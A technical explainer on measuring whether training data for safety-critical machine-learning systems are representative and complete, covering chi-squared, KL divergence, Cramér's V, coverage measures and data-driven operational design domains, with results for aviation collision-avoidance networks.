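Suppose the target for light is 60 percent day, 15 percent dusk and 25 percent night. For the collection with 80, 15 and 5 percent, χ² is about 2,267. With three bins, χ² for a random sample from the target would exceed 5.99 only 5 percent of the time, so the data clearly fail the test at the usual 5 percent significance level. The test relies on an approximation that requires an expected count of at least about five in each bin.

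EASA's guidance lists the chi-squared test as one method for parameters such as altitude or time of day. It also advises developers to set the requirements for a technique before choosing it, so that they do not pick one just because their data pass it.

EASA and Collins Aerospace had already tried such tests in a joint project, Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), and published their work in April 2023. Their network estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last, for use in maintenance on the ground. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project team compared the durations of flight regimes with the normal distributions prescribed in the ODD. The team mainly used the chi-squared test, but also the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Lilliefors and Anderson-Darling tests, which compare cumulative curves instead of binned counts.

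The ForMuLA team found that data could fail the statistical test even when they looked like a good match on a plot. Changing the significance level changed the result but required further justification. The test was also less reliable when the data set was small and some bins had few or no expected examples. The team demonstrated the approach on only one low-dimensional feature.

Large data sets cause the opposite difficulty, because they can fail the test over small differences from the target. A collection with 61 percent day, 15 percent dusk and 24 percent night misses the target by one percentage point in two categories. With 10,000 frames, χ² is 5.67 and the collection passes. With 1.97 million frames in the same proportions, χ² is about 1,116 and it fails. A collection of 400 frames passes even with 65 percent day and only 20 percent night. A pass can therefore mean either that the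 data match the target or that there are too few frames to reveal a mismatch.

The test also assumes that the examples are independent. Consecutive frames from one drive, or rows from one simulated flight, are not independent, so χ² comes out too large.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence and Cramér's V

Stefani and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail test with two measures of the size of the mismatch. The first is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With target shares p_i and observed shares q_i, it is:

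KL = Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i)

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the light example:

KL = 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.80) + 0.15 · ln(0.15/0.15) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.05) ≈ 0.23

Nearly all of this divergence comes from the shortage of night frames. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them gives about 0.15. With the target first, KL divergence rises steeply when the data lack something the target contains, which is the more dangerous kind of mismatch.

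If a bin in the target has no data, KL becomes infinite. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving every empty bin a share of one in a million. This floor strongly affects the result. For a collection with 85 percent day, 15 percent dusk and no night, KL would be about 2.9 with their floor and about 1.2 with a floor of one in a thousand. KL values are therefore comparable only when engineers use the same floor and bins.

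The second measure is Cramér's V, which removes the effect of sample size from χ². For a comparison with a target, Stefani and colleagues define it as:

V = √(χ² / n) = √( Σ (q_i − p_i)² / p_i )

For the light example, V is √(0.04/0.60 + 0.04/0.25), or about 0.48. For the collection with 61, 15 and 24 percent, V is about 0.02 whether it contains 10,000 frames or 1.97 million.

EASA sets no thresholds for either measure, so Stefani and colleagues propose their own as engineering guidance. They base the thresholds for V on conventions from behavioural science.

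| Rating | KL | V | Meaning for the safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 | Strong evidence of representativeness |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 | Generally acceptable with a rationale |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 | More targeted sampling or other mitigation recommended |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 | Coverage argument weakened |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more | Claim of representativeness at risk |

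On this scale the light data are "moderate" by KL and "fail" by V. Part of the disagreement comes from the scale itself. For small mismatches KL is roughly half of V squared, so a V of 0.30, rated "poor", corresponds to a KL of about 0.045, rated "excellent". If developers require both measures to be acceptable, the outcome for mild mismatches will usually depend on V. None of the thresholds is based on evidence about how often a system fails.

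### Results for two collision-avoidance systems

Stefani and colleagues applied the measures to VerticalCAS, for which they had also checked completeness, and to HorizontalCAS, a related neural network that advises pilots how to turn. They used 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, in which random encounters began about 55 seconds before closest approach and the aircraft started to follow the system's advice at about 30 seconds. The engineers had no operational data, so they chose the targets using expert knowledge and engineering assumptions.

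They require a parameter to pass two steps. First, every bin must contain at least one example. If the parameter passes, they then compare the distributions, and both KL and V must reach an agreed rating, such as "good" or better.

| Parameter | Target | Range utilisation | Bin coverage | KL | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VerticalCAS** | | | | | |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 92.96% | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
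| Own vertical rate | Normal | 87.80% | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 374.85% | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| **HorizontalCAS** | | | | | |
| Distance to other aircraft | Uniform | 173.95% | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| Bearing of other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
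| Relative heading | Uniform | 100% | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 469.36% | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 272.62% | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Four of the eight parameters pass both steps, and the other four fail at the first. The range utilisation of 374.85 percent means the recordings ran far outside the 40 seconds in the ODD, partly because they continued after the aircraft had passed each other. The comparison of distributions uses only the rows inside the ODD.

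Relative altitude shows most clearly what range utilisation and bin coverage can miss. The ODD runs from 2,800 feet below to 2,800 feet above, and the data span 93 percent of that range and fill almost 90 percent of the bins. Yet most of the rows lie within 500 feet of zero, whereas the normal target is broad. The largest contributions to KL come from altitudes between a few hundred and about 2,000 feet on either side, where the data contain far fewer encounters than the target.

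The mismatch may come from the target as much as from the data. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small relative altitudes, so a target derived from surveillance records of real traffic would probably be narrower and the mismatch smaller. Generating more simulated encounters at 1,500 feet to lower the KL divergence could make the data less like real traffic.

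### A discrepancy in the values of V

In the table, V is more lenient than KL for three parameters, the reverse of the light example. Stefani and colleagues attribute this to empty bins, which inflate KL. Empty bins cannot fully explain the result for bearing, where fewer than 1 percent of the bins are empty and add less than 0.1 to a KL of 1.12. Another possible explanation, which their study does not discuss, is that the tabulated values do not follow from V = √(χ²/n).

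The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that V under this formula is at least the sum of the absolute differences between observed and target shares. If the altitude target has a standard deviation of 933 feet, a third of the distance from zero to either limit, about 41 percent of the target lies within 500 feet of zero. If 90 percent of the data lie there, V must be at least 2 × (0.90 − 0.41) = 0.98. Even if only 60 percent of the data were that close, V would have to be at least 0.38, but the value in the table is 0.168.

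The result for time to closest approach in VerticalCAS can be checked without assuming the target's width. Allowing for rounding, a V of 0.0013 with at most 1.97 million rows means χ² is no more than about 3.6. With 100 bins, data fail the chi-squared test only when χ² is above about 123. Yet Stefani and colleagues report that this parameter failed decisively at every number of bins they tried.

They may have divided χ² by k − 1 as well as by n, which for 100 bins makes V about ten times smaller. In their discussion, they describe V as normalised by both the sample size and the degrees of freedom (k − 1). Undoing that division would raise V to about 1.7 for relative altitude, 2.3 for own vertical rate and 2.8 for bearing, so all three would fail by both measures. The rating for distance to the other aircraft would also fall from "excellent" to "moderate", below the suggested pass mark.

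The extra division does not fully explain the disagreement between KL and V. For the other aircraft's speed, which has 20 bins, the corrected V of about 0.09 would correspond to a KL of about 0.004, a tenth of the tabulated value. This does not affect the conclusion about altitude, which is based on KL and the shape of the data. But the apparent disagreement is only weak evidence that the two measures capture different things.

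### Gaps that single parameters conceal

A data set can match the target for every parameter and still lack a combination of conditions. Suppose that 25 percent of driving takes place at night and 4 percent in fog, independently of each other, so that 1 percent takes place on foggy nights. A collection of 10,000 frames has 2,500 at night and 400 in fog, but all 400 fog frames were taken in daytime or at dusk. KL and V are zero for both light and fog, yet the collection has none of the 100 foggy-night frames it should have.

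Comparing the two parameters jointly may not reveal the gap either. With four categories (fog or no fog, at night or not), KL is about 0.08 and V about 0.12, and both count as "good" in the table. The measures weight each mismatch by how common the condition is, so the absence of a rare condition barely affects them. The requirement for an example in every bin would reveal this gap if the bins are combinations of both parameters.

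In the VerticalCAS collision-avoidance data, each parameter on its own fills between 64 and 100 percent of its bins. But in the completeness check by Stefani and colleagues, which used slightly different ranges and intervals, the rows filled only 3.36 percent of the combined cells.

Stefani and colleagues leave such gaps to the completeness analysis, which they carry out second because adding data to correct one parameter's distribution also changes which combinations are present. Adding data for the missing combinations then shifts the distributions that passed the first check, so engineers have to repeat both checks.

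Even a joint comparison of all tagged parameters leaves out much of what an image contains. EASA's guidance says such parameters may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. As an alternative, it describes a function that takes a whole data set and returns the probability that the set comes from the intended distribution. Developers check the function on sets known to come from inside and outside that distribution, and these sets don't need labels.

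The measures in the table suit systems with a few numerical inputs. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation for Collins Aerospace, proposes starting with such systems for highly critical functions and excluding images at first. Engineers can also apply distribution tests to the inputs a system receives during operation.

### Faithful samples and deliberate oversampling

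If foggy nights with heavy occlusion make up 0.2 percent of encounters, developers who sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur need 150,000 frames to obtain 300 showing this combination. They could instead oversample it, collecting 300 frames deliberately by sending cars out on foggy nights or staging the scene. Oversampling gives the algorithm more to learn from and the testers enough cases to estimate an error rate.

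Oversampling can make measures of representativeness worse. Suppose the developers collect equal numbers of frames by day, at dusk and at night. V is then 0.61 against the target of 60, 15 and 25 percent, which is worse than the 0.48 for the collection with only 5 percent at night. KL improves from 0.23 to 0.16 but remains "moderate". The even collection has 3,333 night frames instead of 500, so it is surely the better training set for a detector that performs poorly in the dark.

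The case for faithful sampling is strongest in testing. Suppose the detector is right on 99 percent of day frames, 97 percent of dusk frames and 90 percent of night frames. Its accuracy in use will be 96.5 percent. A test set of 80 percent day, 15 percent dusk and 5 percent night frames would give 98.3 percent, and one split equally among the three would give 95.3 percent. EASA's guidance also requires representative data for generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how far errors in operation can exceed errors seen in development. These bounds assume that the development data come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation.

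Matching the proportions found in use can matter in training too. If pedestrians appear in half of the staged foggy frames but only one in fifty foggy frames on the road, the detector may learn to expect a pedestrian whenever there is fog, and the car may brake when no one is there.

For representativeness, EASA asks in its guidance for data sampled according to the right distribution. For completeness, it suggests projecting the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot and expects the points to fill the plot evenly, with developers thinning out clusters and adding examples to empty areas. A data set can meet both expectations only if conditions in use are evenly spread. The guidance allows stratified sampling, in which developers draw separately from each condition, and synthetic data to fill gaps. EASA's research project on approving machine learning provides a selection grid of methods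 for both properties. EASA asks for both properties in each of the training, validation and test sets, so developers cannot meet the expectations by oversampling for training and sampling from the right distribution for testing.

Developers can prescribe a target distribution that deliberately contains more hazards than real traffic, and document why. The system's average accuracy on data that follow this target will then no longer equal its accuracy in use. Developers can still calculate the accuracy in use by measuring accuracy separately in each condition and weighting the results by the expected shares, here 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. This works only if they know the shares and if the frames within each condition are typical of it. Frames from foggy nights staged on a test track may not be typical of foggy nights in real traffic.

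Developers can also apply weights in training. In the collection with 5 percent of frames at night, multiplying the weight of each night frame by 5 and of each day frame by 0.75 gives the target proportions of 60, 15 and 25 percent. This corrects the proportions but adds no variety, because the collection still has only 500 different night frames.

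## Measuring how close an input lies to the training data

When engineers count examples in cells, the result depends on where the boundaries lie. With intervals of 50 metres, pedestrians at 49 and 51 metres fall into different cells, while pedestrians at 1 and 49 metres share one. Engineers can avoid boundaries by measuring how far an input lies from the training examples, or how densely the examples surround it.

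An invented data set of five frames shows how these measures differ. Each frame has two numbers from 0 to 10, the first for the pedestrian's distance in tens of metres and the second for the darkness of the scene. Three frames show people in good light, at (1, 1), (5, 1) and (9, 1). The other two show people close to the car in darker scenes, at (1, 5) and (1, 9). The developers want to judge how close two new inputs lie to these frames. Input A, at (5, 2), shows a person 50 metres away in fairly good light. Input B, at (4, 4), shows a person 40 metres away at dusk.

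### Nearest neighbours and the covering radius

The simplest measure is the distance from an input x to its k-th nearest training example:

r_k(x) = the k-th smallest of the distances ‖x − x_i‖

The nearest example is 1 unit from A and 3.16 units from B. With k = 3, the distances are 4.12 and 4.24, so the two inputs look almost equally isolated. A is close to only one example, and if that example has a wrong label, A has no reliable support. A larger k guards against this unless the data contain near-duplicates. For example, five almost identical frames from one slow drive make r₅ nearly as small as r₁.

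Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues extended the idea of coverage from categories to continuous values. They treat a point as covered if the training set contains "enough" similar examples, meaning that r_k(x) is below a chosen radius. When there are few attributes, they find every uncovered region using Voronoi diagrams, which divide a space according to which examples are nearest. For many attributes, they use a randomised approximation. Checking a single input takes only one distance calculation per training example.

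The covering radius describes a whole data set with one number. It is the largest distance from any point of the domain D to its nearest example:

ρ = max over x in D of min over i of ‖x − x_i‖

In the invented data, ρ is 9.06, and the worst point is the corner (10, 10), a person 100 metres away in complete darkness. One more frame at (7, 7) would reduce ρ to 4.24. The covering radius also appears in a bound on a model's error. This bound applies only if the model's output and the right answer change gradually between neighbouring inputs.

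Because ρ depends only on the worst point, it does not measure how much of the domain is empty. The worst point may also be a combination of values that cannot occur. Finding this point exactly is practical only when the domain has few dimensions. In higher dimensions, engineers can test many random points, but they may miss the largest hole and underestimate ρ. Halving ρ takes about four times as many well-placed examples in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten.

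### Density estimates, spheres and convex hulls

A kernel density estimate places a smooth bump on every training example and averages the bumps. With bell-shaped bumps of width h in d dimensions, the estimate is:

f(x) = (1/n) · Σ (2πh²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²)

The choice of h largely determines the result. In the invented data, the density at A is about 45 times the density at B when h = 1, but only 10 percent higher when h = 3. A small h makes every space between examples look like a gap, and a large h hides real gaps. Because the estimate divides by n, ten times as many frames with the same spread would leave f unchanged, even though every region would contain ten times as many examples. Developers can use n · f(x) to measure how much data supports an input. Each input requires one bump calculation per example.

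Another approach draws a sphere of radius r around each example and measures what share of the domain the spheres fill:

coverage = volume of (B(x₁, r) ∪ … ∪ B(x_n, r)) / volume of D

Here B(x_i, r) is the sphere of radius r around example i. With r = 3, the five circles in the invented data have a total area of 141 and the square has an area of 100, so adding up the circles gives a coverage of 141 percent. Only about 62 percent of the square lies within 3 units of an example, and this part excludes point B and the dark, distant corner. According to Stefani and colleagues, Hirschle and other engineers examined sphere coverage for aviation in 2024 and found that it can overestimate coverage and even exceed 100 percent, depending on the radius. A union confined to the domain cannot exceed 100 percent, so such values must come from counting overlaps more than once or including parts of spheres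 outside the domain. The exact volume of many overlapping spheres is difficult to calculate in high dimensions, but engineers can estimate it by testing random points.

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the examples. It consists of all their weighted averages:

hull = { Σ λ_i · x_i, where every λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ λ_i = 1 }

In the invented data, the hull is a triangle that covers 32 percent of the square. It contains B, although the nearest example is more than 3 units away. As a measure of coverage, the hull mainly describes the outermost examples. Adding a hundred frames inside the triangle would not change it, but adding one at (10, 10) would enlarge it to 72 percent of the square. Itai, Bar Ilan and Lazebnik (2025) use this sensitivity to detect out-of-distribution data by how strongly anomalies enlarge the hull.

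Testing whether one point lies in the convex hull of the training data is a routine optimisation problem, but the number of faces needed to describe the hull can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Deephull Fast Convex Hull Approximation in High Dimensions* therefore trains a neural network to approximate the boundary. This reduces the computation, but a good approximation still encloses the same gaps in the data.

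Hirschle and colleagues proposed two new measures, one of which uses kernel density estimates. Stefani and colleagues report that the kernel density measure scaled promisingly and could find regions with little data.

### What changes in high dimensions

Every measure of closeness becomes harder to use as the number of dimensions grows. If 10,000 examples form an even grid, the gap between neighbouring examples is about 1 percent of each parameter's range in two dimensions and about 40 percent in ten.

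Distances also become more alike as the number of dimensions, d, grows. For two random points in a cube with sides of length 1, the average squared distance is d/6, so typical distances grow with the square root of d. Their standard deviation stays near 0.24, which is nearly half the average distance in two dimensions but only about 2 percent of it in 1,000 dimensions. With 10,000 random examples in 1,000 dimensions, the example nearest to a random input is only about an eighth closer than the farthest, so knowing which example is nearest is of little use.

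The calculation assumes that the dimensions vary independently, but neighbouring pixels in an image usually have similar colours, and real images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Distances between real images are therefore more informative than distances between random points, though how much more depends on the data.

The convex hull has a further problem. To lie inside it, an input must at least fall between the smallest and largest training values in every dimension. With 10,000 training examples, a new value in one dimension does so with probability 1 − 2/10,001. A small colour image consists of about 100,000 numbers. If they were independent, the probability that all of them fell within range would be:

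(1 − 2/10,001)^100,000 ≈ 0.000000002

Correlation between pixels raises this probability, but the hull fills only part of the box defined by these ranges, which lowers it. In 2021 Balestriero and colleagues argued that for data sets with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never lies inside the hull of the training set. Networks still label most new images correctly, so lying outside the hull in pixel space is not a useful warning of failure.

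### Measured quantities or a network's representation

Before measuring distances, engineers have to choose the feature space. For systems with a few numerical inputs, they can use the measured quantities directly, but the units affect the distances. In the VerticalCAS collision-avoidance data, relative altitude spans 3,000 feet and time to closest approach spans 60 seconds. Without scaling, a difference of 10 seconds counts as much as a difference of 10 feet. Dividing each quantity by its range removes the effect of units, but it assumes that a tenth of one range matters as much as a tenth of another, which engineers have to justify from how the aircraft move.

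Engineers usually measure distances between images in a network's internal representation, because pixel values are a poor measure of which differences matter. Shifting a camera slightly changes almost every pixel without changing what the car should do. The car may need to brake when a small child steps out from behind a van, even though few pixels change. For example, a tutorial for DataEval, a software tool for assessing data sets, shows how to measure coverage on images of handwritten digits. The first step is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (here ten) and learns to reconstruct the image from them.

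Distances in a model's learned feature space can help find its errors. Yousefzadeh (2023) defines an ambiguity measure using the convex hull of the training set in that space and the model's decision boundaries, where its predicted class changes. He reports that this measure may detect a considerable portion of a model's mistakes, even on inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

A learned representation can also place a new hazard close to familiar data. Training favours information that helps predict the training labels, and the network may discard the rest. Suppose a person is carrying a mattress, and the detector represents the mattress as a large pale rectangle. The frame may then lie close to hundreds of training frames of parked vans, all labelled "no pedestrian". If the mattress frame a and a van frame b have exactly the same representation, φ(a) = φ(b), then the distance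 between them is zero and the detector's later layers, g, produce the same output for both, g(φ(a)) = g(φ(b)). The measure therefore misses some of the errors it is most needed to catch, those in which the network has discarded the evidence of a hazard.

An autoencoder doesn't depend on labels, but it can fail to encode small objects because they contribute little to the reconstruction error. A larger network trained on more varied images may separate the mattress from the van. However, its distances describe how that network represents the frame, and the detector may represent it differently. Retraining the detector also changes the detector's representation, so engineers have to recalculate distances for every new version.

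People can act more easily on a gap in a measured quantity than on a gap in a representation. If the data contain few examples beyond 60 metres at night, a driver knows where and when to collect more, but a driver cannot plan collection from a gap along the 37th number of a representation. Developers can look at the images nearest to such a gap to guess what it contains, though this helps little if no images are near it.

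### The Feature Space Partitioning Tree

Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, proposed a method that produces readable regions without requiring engineers to choose intervals in advance. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.) Their Feature Space Partitioning Tree divides the feature space into boxes and scores each by how well the training data support it. It works as follows:

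1. **Add imaginary points.** The method compares the training data with imaginary points spread evenly through the space. Separating real from imaginary points amounts to separating dense regions from sparse ones. Nobody has to generate the imaginary points, because the share of them in any part of a box equals that part's share of the volume.
2. **Choose a split.** The algorithm tries cutting the box at different values of each feature and looks for the cut that best separates real from imaginary points.
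3. **Reset the numbers.** Before each split, it sets the number of imaginary points in the box equal to the number of real ones. Otherwise the imaginary points would almost vanish from small boxes after a few splits.
4. **Stop when the data are even.** The algorithm stops dividing a box after several successive splits have achieved almost nothing, or when the box contains very few examples.
5. **Score the boxes.** Each final box receives a score from its number of examples and its side lengths.

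To compare splits, the algorithm uses the Gini index, which measures how mixed a box is. For two kinds of points it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of real points, so a box with equal numbers has an index of 0.5. For a feature scaled from 0 to 1, let F be the share of training examples below the cut s. The weighted index after the cut is:

G(s) = F·s / (F + s) + (1 − F)(1 − s) / (2 − F − s)

If 90 percent of the examples lie in the lower half, a cut at 0.5 gives 0.405, a gain of 0.095. If the examples are evenly spread, F equals s and no cut gives any gain. The algorithm needs to try cuts only at or just below the values of training examples.

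Data can be unevenly distributed even when a single split gives no gain. Suppose the examples fill two diagonally opposite quarters of a square. They look evenly spread along either side, so no first cut helps. But after a cut through the middle, the next cut separates the full quarters from the empty ones. The algorithm therefore stops only after several unsuccessful splits.

Gaps in an irrelevant feature matter less than gaps in an important one. Gu and Easwaran therefore multiply each gain by the feature's importance, which they estimate with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They also multiply it by the share of the feature's full range that the box spans, to avoid cutting the space into very thin slices. The score uses the same weights:

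S(R) = Σ f_j · n_R / (n_R + E · w_j)

Here n_R is the number of examples in box R, f_j is the importance of feature j, and w_j is the share of that feature's range that the box spans. E is set to the number of training examples divided by the number of features. With 1,000 examples and two equally important features, E is 500. A box that spans half of each range then scores 0.62 with 400 examples and 0.04 with 10. But a box that spans 1 percent of each range scores 0.67 with only 10 examples. The score therefore measures density more than the amount of evidence, and a box with very few examples can score high.

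The smallest and largest training values set the outer limits of the space. The splits still assign an input outside these limits to one of the outermost boxes, and the input receives that box's score, so developers need a separate range check.

### What the tree's experiments found

Gu and Easwaran start with two examples in which missing data cause errors. They trained a classifier to recognise when a wall-following robot should turn sharply right, using readings from two sensors. These readings covered only a small part of the input space. The classifier was almost 100 percent accurate on the training samples but only 66 percent accurate on test samples from elsewhere, and it remained highly confident where it had no data. They also trained a neural network on 40 points of a sine curve between 0 and 5 and 10 points between 10 and 15. It fitted the first stretch better than the second and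 failed badly in the gap between them, even though that gap lies inside the convex hull of the data.

The main experiments were less dramatic. For classification, Gu and Easwaran kept only the test cases in which a model's confidence exceeded a threshold, then compared those with high and low tree scores. They used public data for breast-cancer diagnosis (30 features) and robot navigation (24 sensor readings and four possible movements). The table gives some of their results for neural networks, support vector machines (which separate classes by the widest possible margin) and Gaussian processes (which give a probability distribution for each prediction).

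| Task and model | Minimum confidence | Score threshold | Share of cases below it | Accuracy above it | Accuracy below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.80 | 0.2 | 25% | 91.6% | 82.1% |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.80 | 0.4 | 52% | 90.7% | 87.9% |
| Breast cancer, support vector machine | 0.80 | 0.6 | 73% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Robot, neural network | 0.90 | 0.3 | 14% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
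| Robot, support vector machine | 0.90 | 0.6 | 44% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| Robot, support vector machine | 0.90 | 0.9 | 85% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Robot, Gaussian process | 0.60 | 0.3 | 48% | 98.9% | 96.0% |
| Robot, Gaussian process | 0.70 | 0.3 | 42% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The largest difference in accuracy they report is 9.5 percentage points, for breast cancer. The network's average confidence was 0.992 in the well-supported group and 0.981 in the thin one, so its confidence gave little indication of this difference. But the data set contains only 569 cases, so at most about 140 distinct cases can be in the thin group. Even with 140, the true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 88 percent.

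For robot navigation, the differences were often near or below one percentage point, and a few results tied or reversed. For classification, the relationship between score and performance was clearly strong only in some settings, though Gu and Easwaran describe it as strong. They also tested regression by predicting the silica left in iron ore and the forces needed to move a robot arm. Rejecting predictions with very low scores reduced both the average and the largest error.

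The differences are probably small partly because the test cases were drawn at random from the same data as the training cases. Few such cases lie far from all training data, so the experiments mostly compare moderately dense regions with very dense ones. The two-sensor example, where accuracy was 66 percent, is closer to what happens when a system enters conditions missing from its training set.

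Gu and Easwaran acknowledge that their tree gives each feature a single importance for the whole space, although a feature may matter in one region and not in another. They say the method suits tables with few columns, and for images they recommend applying it to features from a network's last layers. They had no way to derive a score threshold from a required confidence level, and suggested conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets limits using held-out examples. A 2026 method uses conformal prediction to set a threshold on closeness to the data, but it controls how often valid inputs fall outside the accepted region, not how often the model is wrong.

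### An ODD built from data

That method comes from the German Aerospace Center, like the completeness check for VerticalCAS. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, construct an ODD from recorded conditions for systems whose limits experts cannot fully describe in advance. They first merge records that differ by less than the recording system's resolution, because duplicates would make the data look denser than they are. The remaining records are the anchor points, each with a bell-shaped local affinity:

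α_i(x) = exp(−½ · (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i))

This equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σ_i sets the width in each dimension. The calculation derives the widths from the median distance between neighbouring anchors, and isolated anchors get much narrower bumps. The combined affinity is:

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − α_i(x))

Two anchors with a local affinity of 0.5 give a combined affinity of 0.75, and five give 0.97. In the invented data, with a fixed width of 3 units, input B has a combined affinity of 0.92, although no single anchor has a local affinity above 0.57. With a width of 1, its combined affinity is about 0.01. An affinity of 0.9 therefore doesn't always indicate the same closeness to the data, so the threshold for belonging to the ODD also has to come from data.

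Christensen and colleagues set this threshold using records held back from the anchors. The developers choose the highest acceptable rate of false exclusions, such as 10 percent. With 999 held-back records, the threshold is then their 100th lowest affinity. A future record from the same source has at most a 10 percent chance of falling below it. This guarantee requires that the held-back and future records be interchangeable. If rows from one simulated flight appear in both the anchors and the held-back records, the held-back rows will lie unusually close to the anchors, and records from a new flight may fall below the threshold more often than planned. The guarantee also does not limit how many invalid conditions the region includes.

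Developers may also have examples of conditions they know lie outside the ODD. After computing the affinities, the algorithm finds the outside point with the highest affinity and narrows the bump that contributes most to it. It repeats this until every known outside point is below a set limit, then calibrates the threshold. The algorithm checks only the outside points supplied, so an unsafe region without such points may remain in the ODD.

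### Benchmark and aviation results

Christensen and colleagues compared their method with six others on artificial ODDs whose true shape they knew, using 1,000 anchors. The table shows five of the seven methods. The scores summarise how well each method ranks points inside the ODD above points outside it, and 1 is perfect. (The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted points that really belong to the ODD, and recall is the share of the ODD's points that the method accepts.)

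| Method | Square with a corner cut off | Ring | Two discs | Banana shape | Five-dimensional shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-based ODD | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Distance to 5th nearest neighbour | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

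The convex hull did well only on the square with a corner cut off. On the next three shapes, it encloses the hole in the ring, the gap between the discs and the hollow of the banana. The five-dimensional shape has no dents or holes, but the hull of 1,000 anchors probably leaves out much of its volume. The Gaussian mixture, which models density with a few large bell curves, beat the kernel-based ODD on all five shapes. Christensen and colleagues, who don't claim the best density estimate, emphasise that their method always gives the same region for the same data, whatever the order of the records, which is useful for certification. The distance to the fifth nearest neighbour also has this property, and its scores are within 0.002 of those of the kernel-based ODD. The kernel-based ODD adds an affinity between 0 and 1 and a way to exclude known outside points.

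The ordinary density estimate scored at least 0.986 in two dimensions but only 0.692 in five, so density estimates may work less well in larger spaces than Hirschle hoped. In five dimensions, the kernel-based method with its threshold fixed at 0.5 accepted 86 percent of the points outside the true region, because the affinities of so many anchors added up. With calibrated thresholds, it excluded between 93.6 and 99.8 percent of outside points in tests on three of the shapes, including the five-dimensional one.

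For the aviation test, Christensen and colleagues used recorded states from VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, with 622,110 and 385,925 anchors respectively, and compared the result with the known ODDs at a million points for each system. Precision was above 0.99 at every threshold. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the known ODDs are parameter ranges, and points close to records within those ranges nearly always lie within them too. With a false-exclusion budget of 10 percent, recall was 0.59 for VerticalCAS and 0.46 for HorizontalCAS. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to the records, which contain no states from large parts of the known ODDs. The low recall therefore reveals the same kind of gap as the completeness check by Stefani and colleagues, in which simulation data filled few of the required cells.

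Another VerticalCAS experiment tested whether the method could exclude a forbidden region in the middle of the data. The region contained encounters with at most 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds to closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of held-out points from this region, while the kernel-based ODD accepted 4.2 percent. Adding 62,192 records from the region as known outside points reduced the kernel-based ODD's rate to 0.55 percent. Few developers will have that many examples of conditions they want to exclude, especially if the conditions are dangerous.

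Christensen and colleagues also compared their aviation regions with seven others built from the same anchors. They measured overlap as the volume two regions share divided by the volume they cover together, using their method's most permissive threshold. For VerticalCAS, the overlap ranged from 0.25 with a density estimate to 0.79 with a clustering method. The choice of method strongly affects which conditions count as close to the data, even with identical records.

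They note that their ODD describes where recorded data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It can therefore include unsafe conditions that were recorded and leave out safe ones that were not. If developers draw the ODD around their data and then check whether the data cover it, the check is circular and will nearly always succeed. They can find missing conditions only by comparing the data with an independent description of the intended use. In the aviation test, the known parameter ranges served that purpose.

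## Why thin data can produce wrong outputs, and how often they do

When a model has no examples to fit, its inductive bias determines the output, which may be right, slightly off or badly wrong. How often it is wrong depends on the task, the model and whether engineers measured the quantities that affect the model's output. Some experiments have found a strong relationship between gaps and errors, and others almost none.

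### Confident outputs far from any example

A small invented classifier shows how confidence can rise where there are no data. Its input is a single number x, and all its training examples lie between 4 and 6. Most of those above 5 show a pedestrian and most of those below 5 do not. Suppose that training produces this function:

confidence in "pedestrian" = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

Confidence rises from 88 percent at x = 6, the edge of the data, to 99.995 percent at x = 10, which is 4 units from the nearest example. The function continues the trend fitted between x = 4 and x = 6. Many neural networks are made of straight-line pieces, and the outermost pieces extend indefinitely, so the networks' confidence usually grows in the same way far from the data.

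Engineers often let a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low, which happens near the decision boundary. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider this reasonable where there are many examples, because the boundary then falls where the classes really overlap. In a region without examples, the boundary's position may depend entirely on inductive bias, so an input's distance from it is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. They recommend always passing rare combinations of features to a person, but a system that has only milliseconds to react cannot do this.

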